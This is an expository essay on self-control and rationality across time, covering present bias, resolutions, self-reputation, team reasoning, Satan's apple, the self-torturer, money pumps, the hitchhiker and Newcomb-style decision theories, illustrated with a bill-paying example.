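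How steeply the monthly selves discount also matters. Ainslie doubts that the formula used for Ruth can support this sort of bargaining in general. Suppose four rewards of 10 arrive ten days apart, the first of them ten days from now, and a person discounts so steeply that the first is worth only 1 to her today. If she discounts at a constant rate, all four together are worth 1.11. If she discounts hyperbolically, so that value falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, they are worth 2.15. Ruth avoids this difficulty because she doesn't discount beyond her present bias, so every later month counts equally. If she also discounted by 15 percent a month, even an endless series of bills would put only about 1.4 at stake, against the 3.75 she would then save by paying late.

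Kirby and Guastello tested the idea in 2001 with students who preferred a smaller sum today to a larger one in six days, but reversed that preference when both sums were ten days further off. The researchers told them they would face the same choice four more times and could choose differently each time. As Bénabou and Tirole report, 33 percent then switched to the larger sum. The figure was 46 percent when the researchers suggested that today's choice was the best guide to the later ones, though with so few participants the difference could be chance. Among students who had to choose once for the whole series, 84 percent took the larger sums. Seeing a choice as one of a series therefore seems to help, but much less than being unable to make exceptions.

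People can also protect a rule by finding exceptions that set no precedent. Ainslie (2015) cites the economist Richard Thaler, who imagines winning $300 in a football lottery and being told to invest it to raise his lifetime income by $20 a year. The advice seems absurd, yet an economics professor would think it frivolous to blow $300 of his salary. Ainslie thinks this is because windfalls are rare, so the professor learns little from spending one about what he will do with his pay. Ruth could likewise excuse a late payment in the month she moves house, but she could use "I was tired" every month. She does have the advantage of a clear line, since a payment either arrives by the due date or it doesn't. Ainslie thinks such lines help explain why more people manage to give up smoking or drinking than to keep weight off, because nobody can give up eating.

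The same process can make failure permanent. In another of Ainslie's examples, a shy student who fails to speak up in class may decide that she "can't talk in class", so that further failures there won't count against her courage elsewhere. If Ruth decides that she is hopeless with bills but good at everything else, paying late no longer threatens her other resolutions, so she has less reason to pay on time.

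This account doesn't require Ruth to act against her present preferences. If a late payment would discourage her later selves, that is one of its effects, and she should already count it under a preference-at-each-time theory. The account also fits time-slice rationality, because she can treat her own record as she would treat a colleague's. It is less clear what she should do if a late payment would indicate how she will act later without influencing it. Under evidential decision theory she should count the bad news, while under causal decision theory she should ignore it and save the 3.

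### A reputation with oneself

Bénabou and Tirole explain why a lapse should change what a person expects of herself by assuming that she doesn't know how strong her will is. She finds out only while she is resisting a temptation. Afterwards she remembers what she did but not how strong the temptation was, so she judges herself by her actions. If she remembered the temptation perfectly, she would learn nothing new from her actions. To support the assumption about memory, they cite evidence that people are bad at remembering the intensity of pain, hunger or craving, and that they tend to remember their motives as better than they were.

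Their model has two periods. In each, the person first decides whether to try. If she tries, she later faces a temptation and either perseveres or gives up. Someone with too little faith in her willpower doesn't try, even though her earlier self would rather she tried and failed than did nothing. A weak-willed person may therefore resist today so that tomorrow's self will have enough faith in her willpower to try.

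Suppose Ruth thinks her β may be either 0.9 (strong-willed) or 0.5 (weak-willed). If it is 0.9, she weighs paying on time at 8 and paying late at 9, so she pays on time anyway. If it is 0.5, she saves 3 by paying late. Next month she will have a chance to check a year's statements for mistakes, and she will start only if she thinks there is at least an even chance that she is strong-willed. Even if she is weak-willed and stops halfway, starting will be worth 10 more to her next month than not starting. She weighs that gain at 5 today.

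Suppose Ruth begins fairly confident. If she is sure to remember a late payment, weak-willed Ruth would give up 5 to save 3 by paying late, so she pays on time. If she might forget it, she pays on time only if the chance of remembering is above 0.6. That gives her a reason to keep records, and Bénabou and Tirole explain the habit of sorting cash into labelled envelopes in the same way. The envelopes don't stop anyone from spending the rent money, but they make the lapse harder to overlook. A late fee on a credit card statement does the same for a late payment.

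Now suppose Ruth initially sees only a one-in-three chance that she is strong-willed. If she were certain to pay on time whether she was strong-willed or weak-willed, she would learn nothing from having paid and wouldn't start on the statements. In equilibrium, weak-willed Ruth pays on time half the time. Of every six people in her position, two are strong-willed and pay, and two of the four weak-willed people also pay, so someone who remembers paying should put her chance of being strong-willed at one-half. At that chance, Ruth is indifferent between starting on the statements next month and not starting, and she starts 60 percent of the time. A punctual payment is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to weak-willed Ruth, which equals what she loses by paying on time.

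This kind of restraint survives even when Ruth knows which bill is the last. Weak-willed Ruth will pay that one late, but until then she has a reason to pay on time, which is to preserve her self-confidence. A bad record is harder to overcome. In the simplest version of the model, a strong-willed person never gives in, so one remembered lapse proves that Ruth is weak. After a year of late payments, she has no reputation to lose. The model also doesn't help sophisticated Ruth, who has always known that her β is 0.5.

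Commitment devices look less attractive on this account. If someone else makes sure Ruth pays this month's bill, she learns nothing about her willpower and may be less ready to rely on it next month. Bénabou and Tirole find that early outside control helps people with very little self-confidence, harms those with a moderate amount and makes no difference to those with a lot.

Fear of looking weak can also make people too strict. Suppose Ruth is in hospital on the due date and paying on time would take an effort of 15. She ought to accept the fee of 10, whatever her β. But if she worries that she will later dismiss the hospital as an excuse, she may pay on time anyway, even if she is strong-willed. Bénabou and Tirole trace some miserliness and overwork to this fear. They also cite an experiment by Kivetz and Simonson in which about a quarter of people preferred a prize such as a massage to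 cash worth at least as much, explaining that they would have spent the cash on something sensible.

Each self in this model does what is best by her own preferences and beliefs at the time, so the model stays within a preference-at-each-time theory. The monthly Ruths share a degree of willpower, β, that lasts from month to month, but they share it only as a fact they can learn about. A Ruth who wanted to know how she would handle temptation could learn just as much from an identical twin with the same β.

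### Selves that want the same thing

A person's selves can fail to cooperate even without present bias. *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents*, a post written in the ninth round of the AI safety research programme MATS, describes agents whose selves all want the same results but still fail to work together. Dean, for example, thinks of himself as hard-working. He would get more done if he went to bed early, but he doesn't trust tomorrow's Dean to use the extra energy, so he stays up and works badly. Charlie does the same because she would feel guilty about going to bed after an unproductive day.

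Distrust alone can keep an agent from following her best plan. Suppose she has a monthly chore and loses 8 units of utility if she does it quickly, or 10 if she does it slowly. She discounts each further month by a tenth and has no present bias, so her selves always agree about which series of choices is best. But each self believes that if any of them ever uses the quick method, all later selves will become careless and lose 20 units a month. Always using the slow method gives a discounted loss of 10/0.1 = 100, while she expects using the quick method once to give a loss of 8 + 0.9 × 200 = 188. She therefore always uses the slow method, although the loss from always using the quick one would have been only 80. Because she never tries the quick method, she never finds out whether her belief is true.

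The post raises the obvious doubt about whether later selves in such a trap would really carry out the threat. In this example, they would not if they always did what was best by their shared goal. Let *W* be the greatest loss that an agent could face from any point on, after any history. She could then use the quick method, lose 8 and face at most 0.9*W* afterwards. If she does what is best, *W* is at most 8 + 0.9*W*, and therefore at most 80, the total loss from always using the quick method. The trap therefore needs either at least one self who would act against the shared goal or false beliefs about what later selves would do. Dean might escape by going to bed early once and seeing what happens.

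The problem is harder for sophisticated Ruth to solve. When she expects her later selves to pay late, she is right, and paying late would serve each later self's own preferences.

The post suggests that people usually rely on an identity instead of working out what their later selves will do. A recovering alcoholic may refuse a drink because she is someone who doesn't drink, and expect her later selves to refuse too. This is a conjecture, and the post doesn't prove that agents with such an identity would coordinate well. An identity could also cause the problem, as it does for Charlie, who stays up because she thinks of herself as hard-working.

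### Keeping faith with someone who has already acted

McClennen's defence of resolute choice relied on a stronger kind of cooperation, in which the later self does her part because the earlier self did hers. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma argues that no account of how the selves are related can support this kind of cooperation.

If the monthly selves are like separate people, the later self never agreed to anything. Thoma changes the story of the two farmers to show why this matters. One farmer harvests half his field, takes a break and comes back to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest without discussing it with him. He may think it would be nice to help in return, but unless he cares about that, it is hard to see why refusing would be irrational. The Ruth of month 2 is in the same position. She has no fee to pay because the Ruth of month 1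 paid on time, but nobody asked her to return the favour.

If the selves are instead one person at different times, then that person has changed her mind. Suppose one farmer promises to help the other harvest, but the other comes to dislike him and decides he would rather harvest alone. It would be bizarre for the first farmer to insist on helping. Thoma thinks it is just as odd for someone to serve preferences she has since replaced. Cooperation would require a later self to be close enough to the earlier one to regard the resolution as her own, but not so close that her new preferences simply replace the old ones. Thoma doubts that both could be true.

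This second objection fits Nora better than Ruth. Any arrangement that makes Nora stop after one episode gives her less than she then wants, but the Ruth of month 2 still prefers that all the remaining bills be paid on time rather than late. She doesn't object to the terms. She would like an exemption for this month, as the Ruth of month 1 did.

But she can't gain anything from the Ruth of month 1, who has already paid. Bratman has objected that cooperating with an earlier self is like cooperating with the dead. Thoma doesn't think this settles the matter, since under Gauthier's test we should sometimes keep a promise to someone who has died. The objection still shows that only Ruth's successors can make it worthwhile for her to pay on time, so each self has to pay one group and hope for a return from another. The last three selves have too few successors to be repaid, so the arrangement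 fails starting with them.

### Asking what the person should do

In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, the philosopher Natalie Gold thinks the trouble lies in the question each self asks. Suppose two people each choose "high" or "low" without consulting. They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently. High seems the obvious choice, but it doesn't follow from standard game theory, because someone who expects the other to choose low should choose low too. The problem disappears if each asks "What should we do?" and then does her part. Gold calls this team reasoning and applies it to one person's selves. Instead of asking what she should do now, Ruth can ask what the person who lasts all year should do, and then do her part.

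The person who lasts all year has no reason to favour any one month. She compares an effort of 8 with a fee of 10 for every bill, so she wants to pay them all on time, for a total of 96 instead of 120. If Ruth takes this view, she pays on time in month 1 and also in month 12, when neither precedent nor reputation would make her do so. She doesn't need to trust her other selves either, because each on-time payment saves 2 whatever happens in the other months.

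That result depends on which version of team reasoning she uses. According to Gold, the economist Robert Sugden treats it as a kind of contract, which people join only if they expect to gain and are assured that the others will join too. The Ruth of month 12 has nothing to gain, so she wouldn't join, and the arrangement would unravel as before. Michael Bacharach, who developed the idea separately, thought of it as a psychological process in which people come to see a problem as "ours". They may then act for the team even if they lose by it individually. Gold prefers this version for the single-person case, since a person's selves don't seem to be parties to a contract.

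But Ruth may not need a team. If she stopped favouring the present, she would also compare 8 with 10 and pay on time. Gold acknowledges that caring equally about all one's selves would be enough in cases with this structure, so she concentrates on cases with a threshold, where no single effort does any good without enough others.

In her example, Jo has two days to prepare for an exam. Each day of studying lowers her payoff by 3, and passing, which requires studying both days, raises it by 10. Over the two days, studying twice is worth 4, studying once is worth −3, and resting is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that tomorrow's Jo will also think as part of a team, today's Jo should study if 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*) is above zero, that is, if *p* is above 3/7. This fits the common feeling that there is no point in starting a diet one is sure to abandon.

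Tomorrow's Jo might rest because, unless she thinks as a team, she cares only about how that day goes for her. Suppose instead that she gave later costs and benefits half weight, as Ruth does. If she had studied on the first day, then on the second she would compare an effort of 3 with a pass worth 5, and study again. On the first day she would compare 3 for that day's effort plus 1.5 for the next day's with 5 for the pass, and start studying. With this present bias, Jo would pass without team reasoning.

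In *Guard against temptation*, Gold (2021) replies to Thoma by distinguishing a self's relationship to the other selves from its relationship to the whole person. As one self among others, the Ruth of month 2 may let her present preferences replace the old ones. But she is also part of the person who lasts all year, and if she identifies with that person, the plan to pay on time is her own. Gold compares the selves to a series of governments. Each inherits laws it didn't pass and is free to repeal them, but it is supposed to govern for the whole country. On this account, a resolution is a plan that an earlier self leaves in memory for any later self who also identifies with the whole person, and remembering it may prompt her to identify that way.

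This explains how Ruth could keep a resolution after reconsidering it, which Holton's account did not. But, as Gold accepts, it doesn't show that she has made a mistake if she remembers the plan, thinks only of this month and pays late. Instrumental reasoning starts from an agent's ends, and Ruth's ends depend on whether she thinks as this month's self or as the person who lasts all year, so she can't use it to choose between the two. An appeal to the greater total benefit would also prove too much, because if Ruth should ignore the boundaries between months because 96 is less than 120, she might equally have to ignore the boundary between herself and her neighbours.

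Gold looks for a reason outside decision theory. One possibility, which she takes from Christine Korsgaard, is that people have projects that take years and can pursue them only if they think of themselves as lasting that long. That may be true of a career or a degree. But it gives Ruth less reason to think of the whole year when she pays a credit card bill, because each bill is over in a month and she can pay it on time without help from her other selves.

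A defender of preference-at-each-time theory can therefore accept that people reason as Gold describes. The defender will say that when Ruth identifies with the person who lasts all year, she prefers to pay on time, and should, and that when she doesn't, she prefers to pay late. Gold's idea of a lasting agent adds to this account only if Ruth ought to take the longer view even in a month when she doesn't want to.

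## Satan's apple and the self-torturer: losses without a change of mind

Ruth loses money because her preferences about each bill reverse as the due date approaches. People can also lose over a series of choices when their preferences never change. This happened to the agent who always did her monthly chore the slow way, but she had false beliefs about her later selves. Eve, in the next case, has no false beliefs and learns nothing along the way that changes her plans.

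### An apple in infinitely many slices

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices. Eve may take and eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if and only if she takes infinitely many. She cares most about staying in the Garden, and after that about eating as much apple as possible.

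Satan advises Eve to consider one slice at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the others, adding slice 1 gives her more apple and she still stays. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave anyway and may as well have slice 1. So she does better by taking slice 1 whatever she does about the rest, and the same is true of every other slice. Eve follows this reasoning for each slice, so she takes them all and has to leave.

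Eve doesn't make the mistake that a man in Purgatory makes in another of their puzzles. He keeps accepting one more day in Hell in return for two more days in Heaven later, so he never gets out of Hell. He judges each offer without considering which later offers he will accept, whereas Satan's advice to Eve holds whatever she does later.

If Eve has to choose all her slices in a single decision, the advice is still wrong. Similar advice would be right in a finite case. Suppose one pair of green trousers looks better than your other trousers with every shirt and every pair of shoes you own. You have finitely many outfits, so at least one is best, and any best outfit includes the green trousers, because switching to them would improve any outfit without them. But Eve has no best selection. Any finite number of slices is better than infinitely many, and one more slice would improve any finite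 selection. She can therefore ignore Satan and take some very large finite number of slices.

Helping her is harder if she decides about the slices in order, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can irrevocably bind herself at the start to take the first million and no more, she again faces a single decision. If she can't, it matters how she thinks each choice will affect the later ones. If she is sure that taking slice 1 would lead her to take them all and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But the influence has to be extremely reliable. If refusing slice 1 left an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later slice, she would still, with probability 1, take infinitely many.

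Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve ought to take every slice if she is sure that none of her choices will affect any later one. She might announce beforehand that she will stop at a million, but when she gets there, a million and one is still better. To make this conclusion easier to accept, they imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, who each decide about one slice for Eve and care only about her. Adviser 37 can't affect the others, so he should recommend taking slice 37, and every other adviser should reason the same way. An evidential decision theorist might tell him to refuse, because his refusal would suggest that similar advisers are refusing too, but Arntzenius and colleagues accept causal decision theory.

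On their view, Eve has made no mistake. They say such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Unlike Ulysses, who wanted the ropes because he expected the song to distort his values, Eve needs to be able to bind herself even though her values never change.

McClennen's defence of resolute choice doesn't help Eve. He doesn't defend a plan if all of the agent's selves would prefer another, and all of Eve's selves would prefer a million and one slices to a million.

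An ordinary intention is sometimes enough to prevent such a loss. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent every time and may end up always saying "0". Arntzenius and colleagues think he was irrational if he could have made winning more likely by forming an intention at the start but didn't. Fred could easily keep it because he never has a reason to break it, while Eve always has a reason to take the next slice.

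Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the principle behind this defence of Eve, that it doesn't count against a decision rule if the rule leads people to disaster only when they can't bind themselves. He argues that the principle has surprising implications for other debates. For example, it would seem to defend the bookmaker's victim too, since she could avoid a sure loss if she could bind herself on Monday to refuse Tuesday's bet.

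### A thousand small steps

Unlike a choice among infinitely many slices, which nobody has to make, the case in Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1993) has only a thousand steps. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may try out different settings, but he must then return to the one he was on and either stay there or move up by one. He can never move down. He receives $10,000 for each step up.

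He prefers the higher of any two neighbouring settings, since it feels the same as the lower one and pays more. But he would rather be at 0 with nothing than at 1000 in agony with $10 million. Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*, so his are *intransitive*. If he moves up every week, he will reach 1000 after about nineteen years and would then gladly give back all the money to return to 0. Quinn thinks most of us are in a similar position when we eat, because one more bite won't make us look fatter but very many will.

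A defender of orthodox decision theory will say that at least one of the steps isn't worth taking. Suppose that the pain at setting 1000 counts as a loss of 5,000 and the $10 million as a gain of 2,000. Each step then adds an average of 5 in pain and only 2 in money, so in at least one step the added pain must outweigh the added money. The self-torturer misses this if he counts every increase he can't feel as zero.

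Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* examines a reply of this kind developed by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy. The wearer tries each setting many times and describes how it feels. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and the next one 96 percent of the time, and otherwise call them "moderately painful." This difference is evidence that the second setting hurts slightly more, even though he can't tell them apart.

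Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that he may care only about how he feels now, not how he would describe the feeling at other times. They also doubt that the reply works for smoking, if each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. Suppose a cigarette gives a pleasure of 1 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disease that counts as a loss of 50,000. The expected loss is 0.5, so the smoker should light this cigarette and, for the same reason, every later one. If the disease counts as a loss of 200,000, she should never smoke. Yet someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits for her health seems reasonable.

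Their third example is Barry, who has chronic back pain. A researcher offers him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. It seems he may accept however bad his pain already is, as long as no more injections will follow. On the orthodox view, there could be a level of pain at which he should refuse. But anyone who thinks he may accept at every level, and that the self-torturer's agony outweighs his fortune, must deny that the gains and losses of the separate steps add up to those of the whole series.

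If refusing a step ended the series, as it does in Tenenbaum and Raffman's version, the self-torturer could protect himself by foresight. Suppose he would accept a total rise of at most 100 settings for the money that comes with it. He would go on to 1000 from any setting of 900 or above. At 899, going on would mean a rise of 101, so he would stop. He would therefore go on to 899 from any setting between 799 and 898, but at 798 he would stop. The stopping points recur every 101 settings, down to 91, so if he starts at 0, he stops at 91 with $910,000. In Quinn's version, he can't end the series this way, because staying put this week doesn't prevent him from moving up next week.

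### Projects with no decisive moment

Tenenbaum and Raffman compare the self-torturer with someone writing a book. The work takes many short efforts, but she could skip any one of them and still finish the book. On a Sunday afternoon, she may therefore prefer to read one more newspaper article. If she always acted on this preference, she would never finish the book.

They call a project like this *vague*, because no exact amount of work is just enough. The writer never reaches a moment when they must work, whereas someone who needs milk and passes seven shops on the way home can skip the first six but must stop at the seventh.

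Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of activity can be irrational even if no single action in it is. A person with a vague project must do enough to carry it out. At many moments, she may also work on it even if, considering that moment alone, she would prefer to do something else. The self-torturer has two vague projects, staying fairly free of pain and making a good amount of money. He must stop at a setting that serves both acceptably, but no single turn of the dial is a mistake. Barry faces only one offer, so he isn't permitted to refuse it for the sake of avoiding pain.

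This explains why an amnesiac self-torturer would seem less irrational. He forgets each step, thinks his pain comes from an injury, and expects no further offers. He turns the dial as many times as the original self-torturer and ends up in the same agony, but he never knows that his choices form a series.

Bratman advises the self-torturer to choose a stopping point, such as 25, and keep to it. He thinks someone who goes past 25 has little reason to expect to stop before 1000, which he will regret reaching. Tenenbaum and Raffman don't see why a rational person should expect to keep going. If he stops at 26, he has more money than at 25 and feels no worse, so it is hard to say what he did wrong. People who take a break from work to surf the web often stop in time without having chosen the minute beforehand. This is a good answer for people with a record of stopping in time. But if the self-torturer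 has already resolved to stop at 25, 50 and 75 and gone past each, Bratman's prediction looks right.

The vague-projects account doesn't fit time-slice rationality, because it allows a series of choices to be irrational when the agent is not irrational at any moment. Andreou's recent work might suit a defender of synchronic requirements better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that instrumental rationality depends on people's appraisals of outcomes as well as their preferences, so some outcomes in a circle of preferences can be acceptable and others unacceptable. The self-torturer has such appraisals at every moment. But "acceptable" is vague too, and he would struggle to name an acceptable setting for which the next one up is unacceptable.

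### Trading in a circle

Other people can exploit intransitive preferences. In the encyclopedia's example, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a dollar for each improvement. He starts with C and $100. He pays to exchange C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and ends up with C and $97. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes introduced this *money pump* in 1955 to argue that such preferences are irrational.

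Alex can avoid the loss if he knows which offers are coming and each depends on his accepting the one before. He foresees that he would exchange A for C, so accepting A would leave him with C and $97. He would rather keep B and $99, so he makes the first trade and stops.

In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2013), Hedden uses a version by Tom Dougherty in which foresight doesn't help. You own three pies and prefer apple to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple.

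| Deal | You give | You get | Your pies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cherry and 10 cents | Blueberry | Apple, blueberry, blueberry |
| 2 | Blueberry and 10 cents | Apple | Apple, apple, blueberry |
| 3 | Apple and 10 cents | Cherry | Apple, blueberry, cherry |

You will get all three offers whatever you do, so refusing one doesn't protect you from the others. Similarly, paying one bill on time doesn't change Ruth's later choices. You accept each deal because you prefer its result, and you end up with the same pies and 30 cents less.

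You can suffer a similar loss without a circle of preferences. Suppose you have no preference between a scuba trip and a safari, and adding $50 to either one wouldn't make you prefer it. You put $50 in the box with the scuba trip and then take the box with the safari. You could have had the safari and the $50. Doody's game show with the skiing and beach holidays adds a change of mind to this kind of case.

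Defenders of the money-pump argument infer from the loss that your preferences are defective at each moment, so that every one of your selves is irrational. Hedden objects that an attitude can be harmful without being irrational. People may be happier and more successful if they overestimate their own talents, but that doesn't make an accurate opinion irrational. He suggests that circular preferences may be irrational for a separate reason. You have reason to prefer one thing to another only if you have more reason to want it, and you can't have more reason to want A than B, B than C, and C than A. On this view, the loss of 30 cents results from irrational preferences but doesn't prove that they are irrational, because rational people can suffer the same kind of loss.

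Eve may be open to a money pump. After taking every slice, she would pay to undo the whole series, and she could then start again. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* uses her case to show that this can happen to someone whose preferences have no obvious defect. If the proposed ways of rescuing her fail, being open to a money pump doesn't prove that a person's preferences are irrational.

### Options as decisions

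Hedden presents what he considers the best argument against preferences that lead to such losses. Given your preferences among the pies, you ought to accept each deal. But you also ought not to accept all three, since you would rather refuse them all. So whatever you do, you will do something you ought not to do. A rational person never does that, so no rational person has such preferences. Hedden attacks the argument's assumption that "ought" applies to a series of actions as well as to each choice.

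Hedden thinks that a theory of rationality should guide people, help us assess them and predict what rational people will do. For something to be an option, therefore, you must be able to do it and believe that you can, and your options must depend only on your beliefs and desires. Suppose two hikers at a swollen creek have the same beliefs and desires, but only one is strong enough to cross. If crossing were an option for her alone, the theory might require her to cross and the other to go home, even though neither knows more than the other about her own strength. But both can decide to try. Hedden concludes that your options at any moment are just the decisions you can make then.

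Refusing all three deals is therefore never an option, though *deciding* to refuse them may be. If you believe you would carry out that decision, accepting all three one by one is a mistake, because you could have decided on a series you preferred. If you believe that nothing you decide now will affect your later choices, you should accept the first deal, and later the second and the third. You then lose 30 cents without having made a wrong decision. A reasonable but false belief can also lead to a loss without a wrong decision. Parfit's Russian nobleman may sign away half his inheritance at twenty, confident that he will stick to a decision to give nothing more at sixty.

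The third condition is open to challenge. Suppose a demon will strike you down if you are about to decide to cross the creek. You can't make that decision, although your beliefs and desires are the same as they would be without the demon. Hedden replies that the rational "ought" doesn't apply to you in that situation. That reply is awkward, because you may know nothing about the demon and can still think sensibly or foolishly about whether to cross.

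### Does this excuse too much?

Professor Procrastinate is invited to write an article for a prestigious volume. It would be best to accept and write it, and worst to accept and not write it. She believes that if she accepts, she will keep putting off the work. According to Hedden, she ought to decline, and there is no sense in which she ought to accept and write the article. This view seems to let her use her laziness as an excuse.

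Hedden answers that we can criticize her for something other than declining. She may have no good evidence that she would put off the work. If she does have good evidence, it may come from past weakness of will. If she really is weak-willed now, and weakness of will is a failure of rationality, she may be irrational because she can't control her later selves through her present decisions. But if her evidence is good though misleading, and doesn't come from past irrationality, Hedden thinks she is beyond criticism.

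He leaves open whether weakness of will is a failure of rationality. If rationality includes the ability to bind yourself by deciding, then Eve is irrational because she lacks that ability, even though she chose correctly about every slice. Arntzenius and colleagues deny that lacking this ability is a defect in rationality. Someone who disagrees could still hold that all requirements of rationality are synchronic, since an agent either has the ability at a given moment or doesn't.

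The self-torturer is a harder test for Hedden, because he seems irrational and the amnesiac doesn't, though both turn the dial equally often. Hedden can often explain the difference. If the self-torturer has broken twenty resolutions to stop and tells himself at 300 that he will stop at 310, his belief goes against his evidence. The amnesiac has no such evidence. But if the self-torturer correctly believes that he will eventually reach 1000 whatever he decides today, Hedden has no more grounds for criticizing him than for criticizing Eve. That may be the right result. We think him foolish partly because we assume he could stop, and if he has no influence over his later choices, it seems more natural to pity him.

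On Hedden's view, even a short action like going to the shop involves several steps, such as putting on your shoes, leaving the house and walking down the street, so strictly speaking, the most you ever ought to do is decide to go. People will still say that someone ought to have gone to the shop. If they can say this loosely, a critic of Hedden may ask why they can't say just as loosely that Ruth ought to have paid on time all year.

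### What a reversal adds

Ruth loses by each late payment, judged from a standpoint that doesn't favour the present. For example, we can say what she lost by paying the March bill late. Eve doesn't lose by taking any particular slice, because each one is worth taking from every standpoint she ever has.

Ruth and Eve also need different kinds of help. Ruth would welcome, a month ahead, a guarantee that covered a single bill. If someone made Eve leave slice 37, she would only have less to eat. She needs a limit on the whole series, as the self-torturer does.

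Someone who thinks that all requirements of rationality are synchronic can say that Ruth is wrong to give next month's fee half weight, or that her preference on the due date misrepresents what she cares about. Neither criticism applies to Eve, who would rather have a million and one slices than a million even before she takes the first.

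## The hitchhiker: when new information undoes the plan

Ruth learns nothing new about her bill in the month before it is due. In a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man keeps the same values but learns something that gives him reason to drop his plan.

A hitchhiker is stranded in the desert at midnight after his car breaks down. The only other driver nearby would take him to the city for a reward, but he can't pay her until they get there, and she is good at telling whether people will pay. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, sets the reward at $1,000 and assumes that the hitchhiker cares only about getting home and keeping his money, that he can't bind himself in advance, and that the driver can't penalize him for refusing to pay.

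Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him, and the driver rescues 90 percent of the people who would pay and 10 percent of those who wouldn't.

| When he compares the plans | Pay in the city | Keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| In the desert | 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100 | 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000 |
| In the city | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |

The hitchhiker always likes a free rescue best, a paid rescue second and no rescue least. In the desert he doesn't know whether the driver will rescue him, and his chances are much better if he is someone who will pay. In the city he knows she has rescued him, so paying would cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing. But if he will reason this way in the city, the driver will probably leave him in the desert.

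Parfit imagines that the hitchhiker can't lie convincingly, so the driver can tell what he believes he will do. Greene points out that this helps her only if his belief is a good guide to what he will do. If she can see that he sincerely intends to pay but will change his mind, she has no reason to stop. In the toxin puzzle, by contrast, the billionaire would reward the intention even if it didn't last.

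### A million dollars in plain view

Greene shows that the hitchhiker's problem has the same structure as the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes a being who predicts people's choices and sets out two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1 million if the being predicted that you would take only B, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The transparent version differs from the original in that you can see into B before you choose, and the being has put the million there only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing the million.

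Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in either version, because your choice can't change what is in B. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only B if you can't see inside, because that choice is evidence that B contains the $1 million. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, the expected value of taking only B is $900,000, while that of taking both is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. But if you can see into B, your choice gives you no further evidence about its contents, so evidential decision theory also recommends taking both.

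An evidential agent could therefore use a closed box as a commitment device. Suppose someone offers to open box B before she chooses, and she thinks the predictor took into account whether she would look. She should pay up to $799,000 to keep the box shut, because she would take both boxes if she saw inside. Greene thinks this is absurd. He argues that if she knows she would take both boxes whatever she saw, she should take both without looking. He thinks a satisfactory theory must give the same advice whether the box is open or closed.

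With these sums, people who leave the $1,000 do better on average even if the predictor is right only slightly more than 50.05 percent of the time. Greene thinks that people often play both roles, predicting their own choices and then making them. Suppose a runner can't face his usual four laps of the park, so he tells himself that he only has to run three today. If he predicts that after three laps he will think it best to run the fourth, he will stay home and get no exercise. He will go out only if he expects to stop at three.

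### Choosing a policy before looking

*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends paying the driver. A policy specifies what to do after each thing you might observe. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before the observations arrived, even if another act looks better now. The hitchhiker pays in the city because, in the desert, paying was worth $899,100 and refusing was worth $100,000. With the transparent boxes, the best policy is to take only B if it is full and both boxes if B is empty.

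An updateless agent doesn't need to have made a plan, unlike McClennen's resolute chooser. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Greene takes from the philosopher James Joyce, a psychologist stops you on the way to the bank and offers you $1,000. She says that last Friday she deposited $1 million in your account if she predicted that you would refuse. In Greene's variation, you check your balance on your phone before answering and see the million. You have never heard of the offer, so you have no resolution to keep. A resolute chooser therefore takes the $1,000, while an updateless agent refuses it because she would have planned to refuse if she had considered the offer beforehand.

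Greene proposes a similar rule, *inceptive maximization*: follow the plan that would have maximized expected value at the beginning. Meacham had earlier described a theory based on the overall strategy you would choose using your initial credences. Greene objects that this may leave out the wrong information, because the relevant plan is the one that was best before the prediction, which may not be the one you would choose if you knew less.

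Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* treats an agent's decision as the result of a computation that the predictor can also work out. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) develops this idea into the theory of the same name. As Levinstein and Soares explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), the agent asks which output of her decision function would lead to the best result, instead of which physical act would. If two agents with the same decision function must each cooperate or defect, each can reason that she is effectively choosing for both. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) uses this reasoning to recommend cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma.

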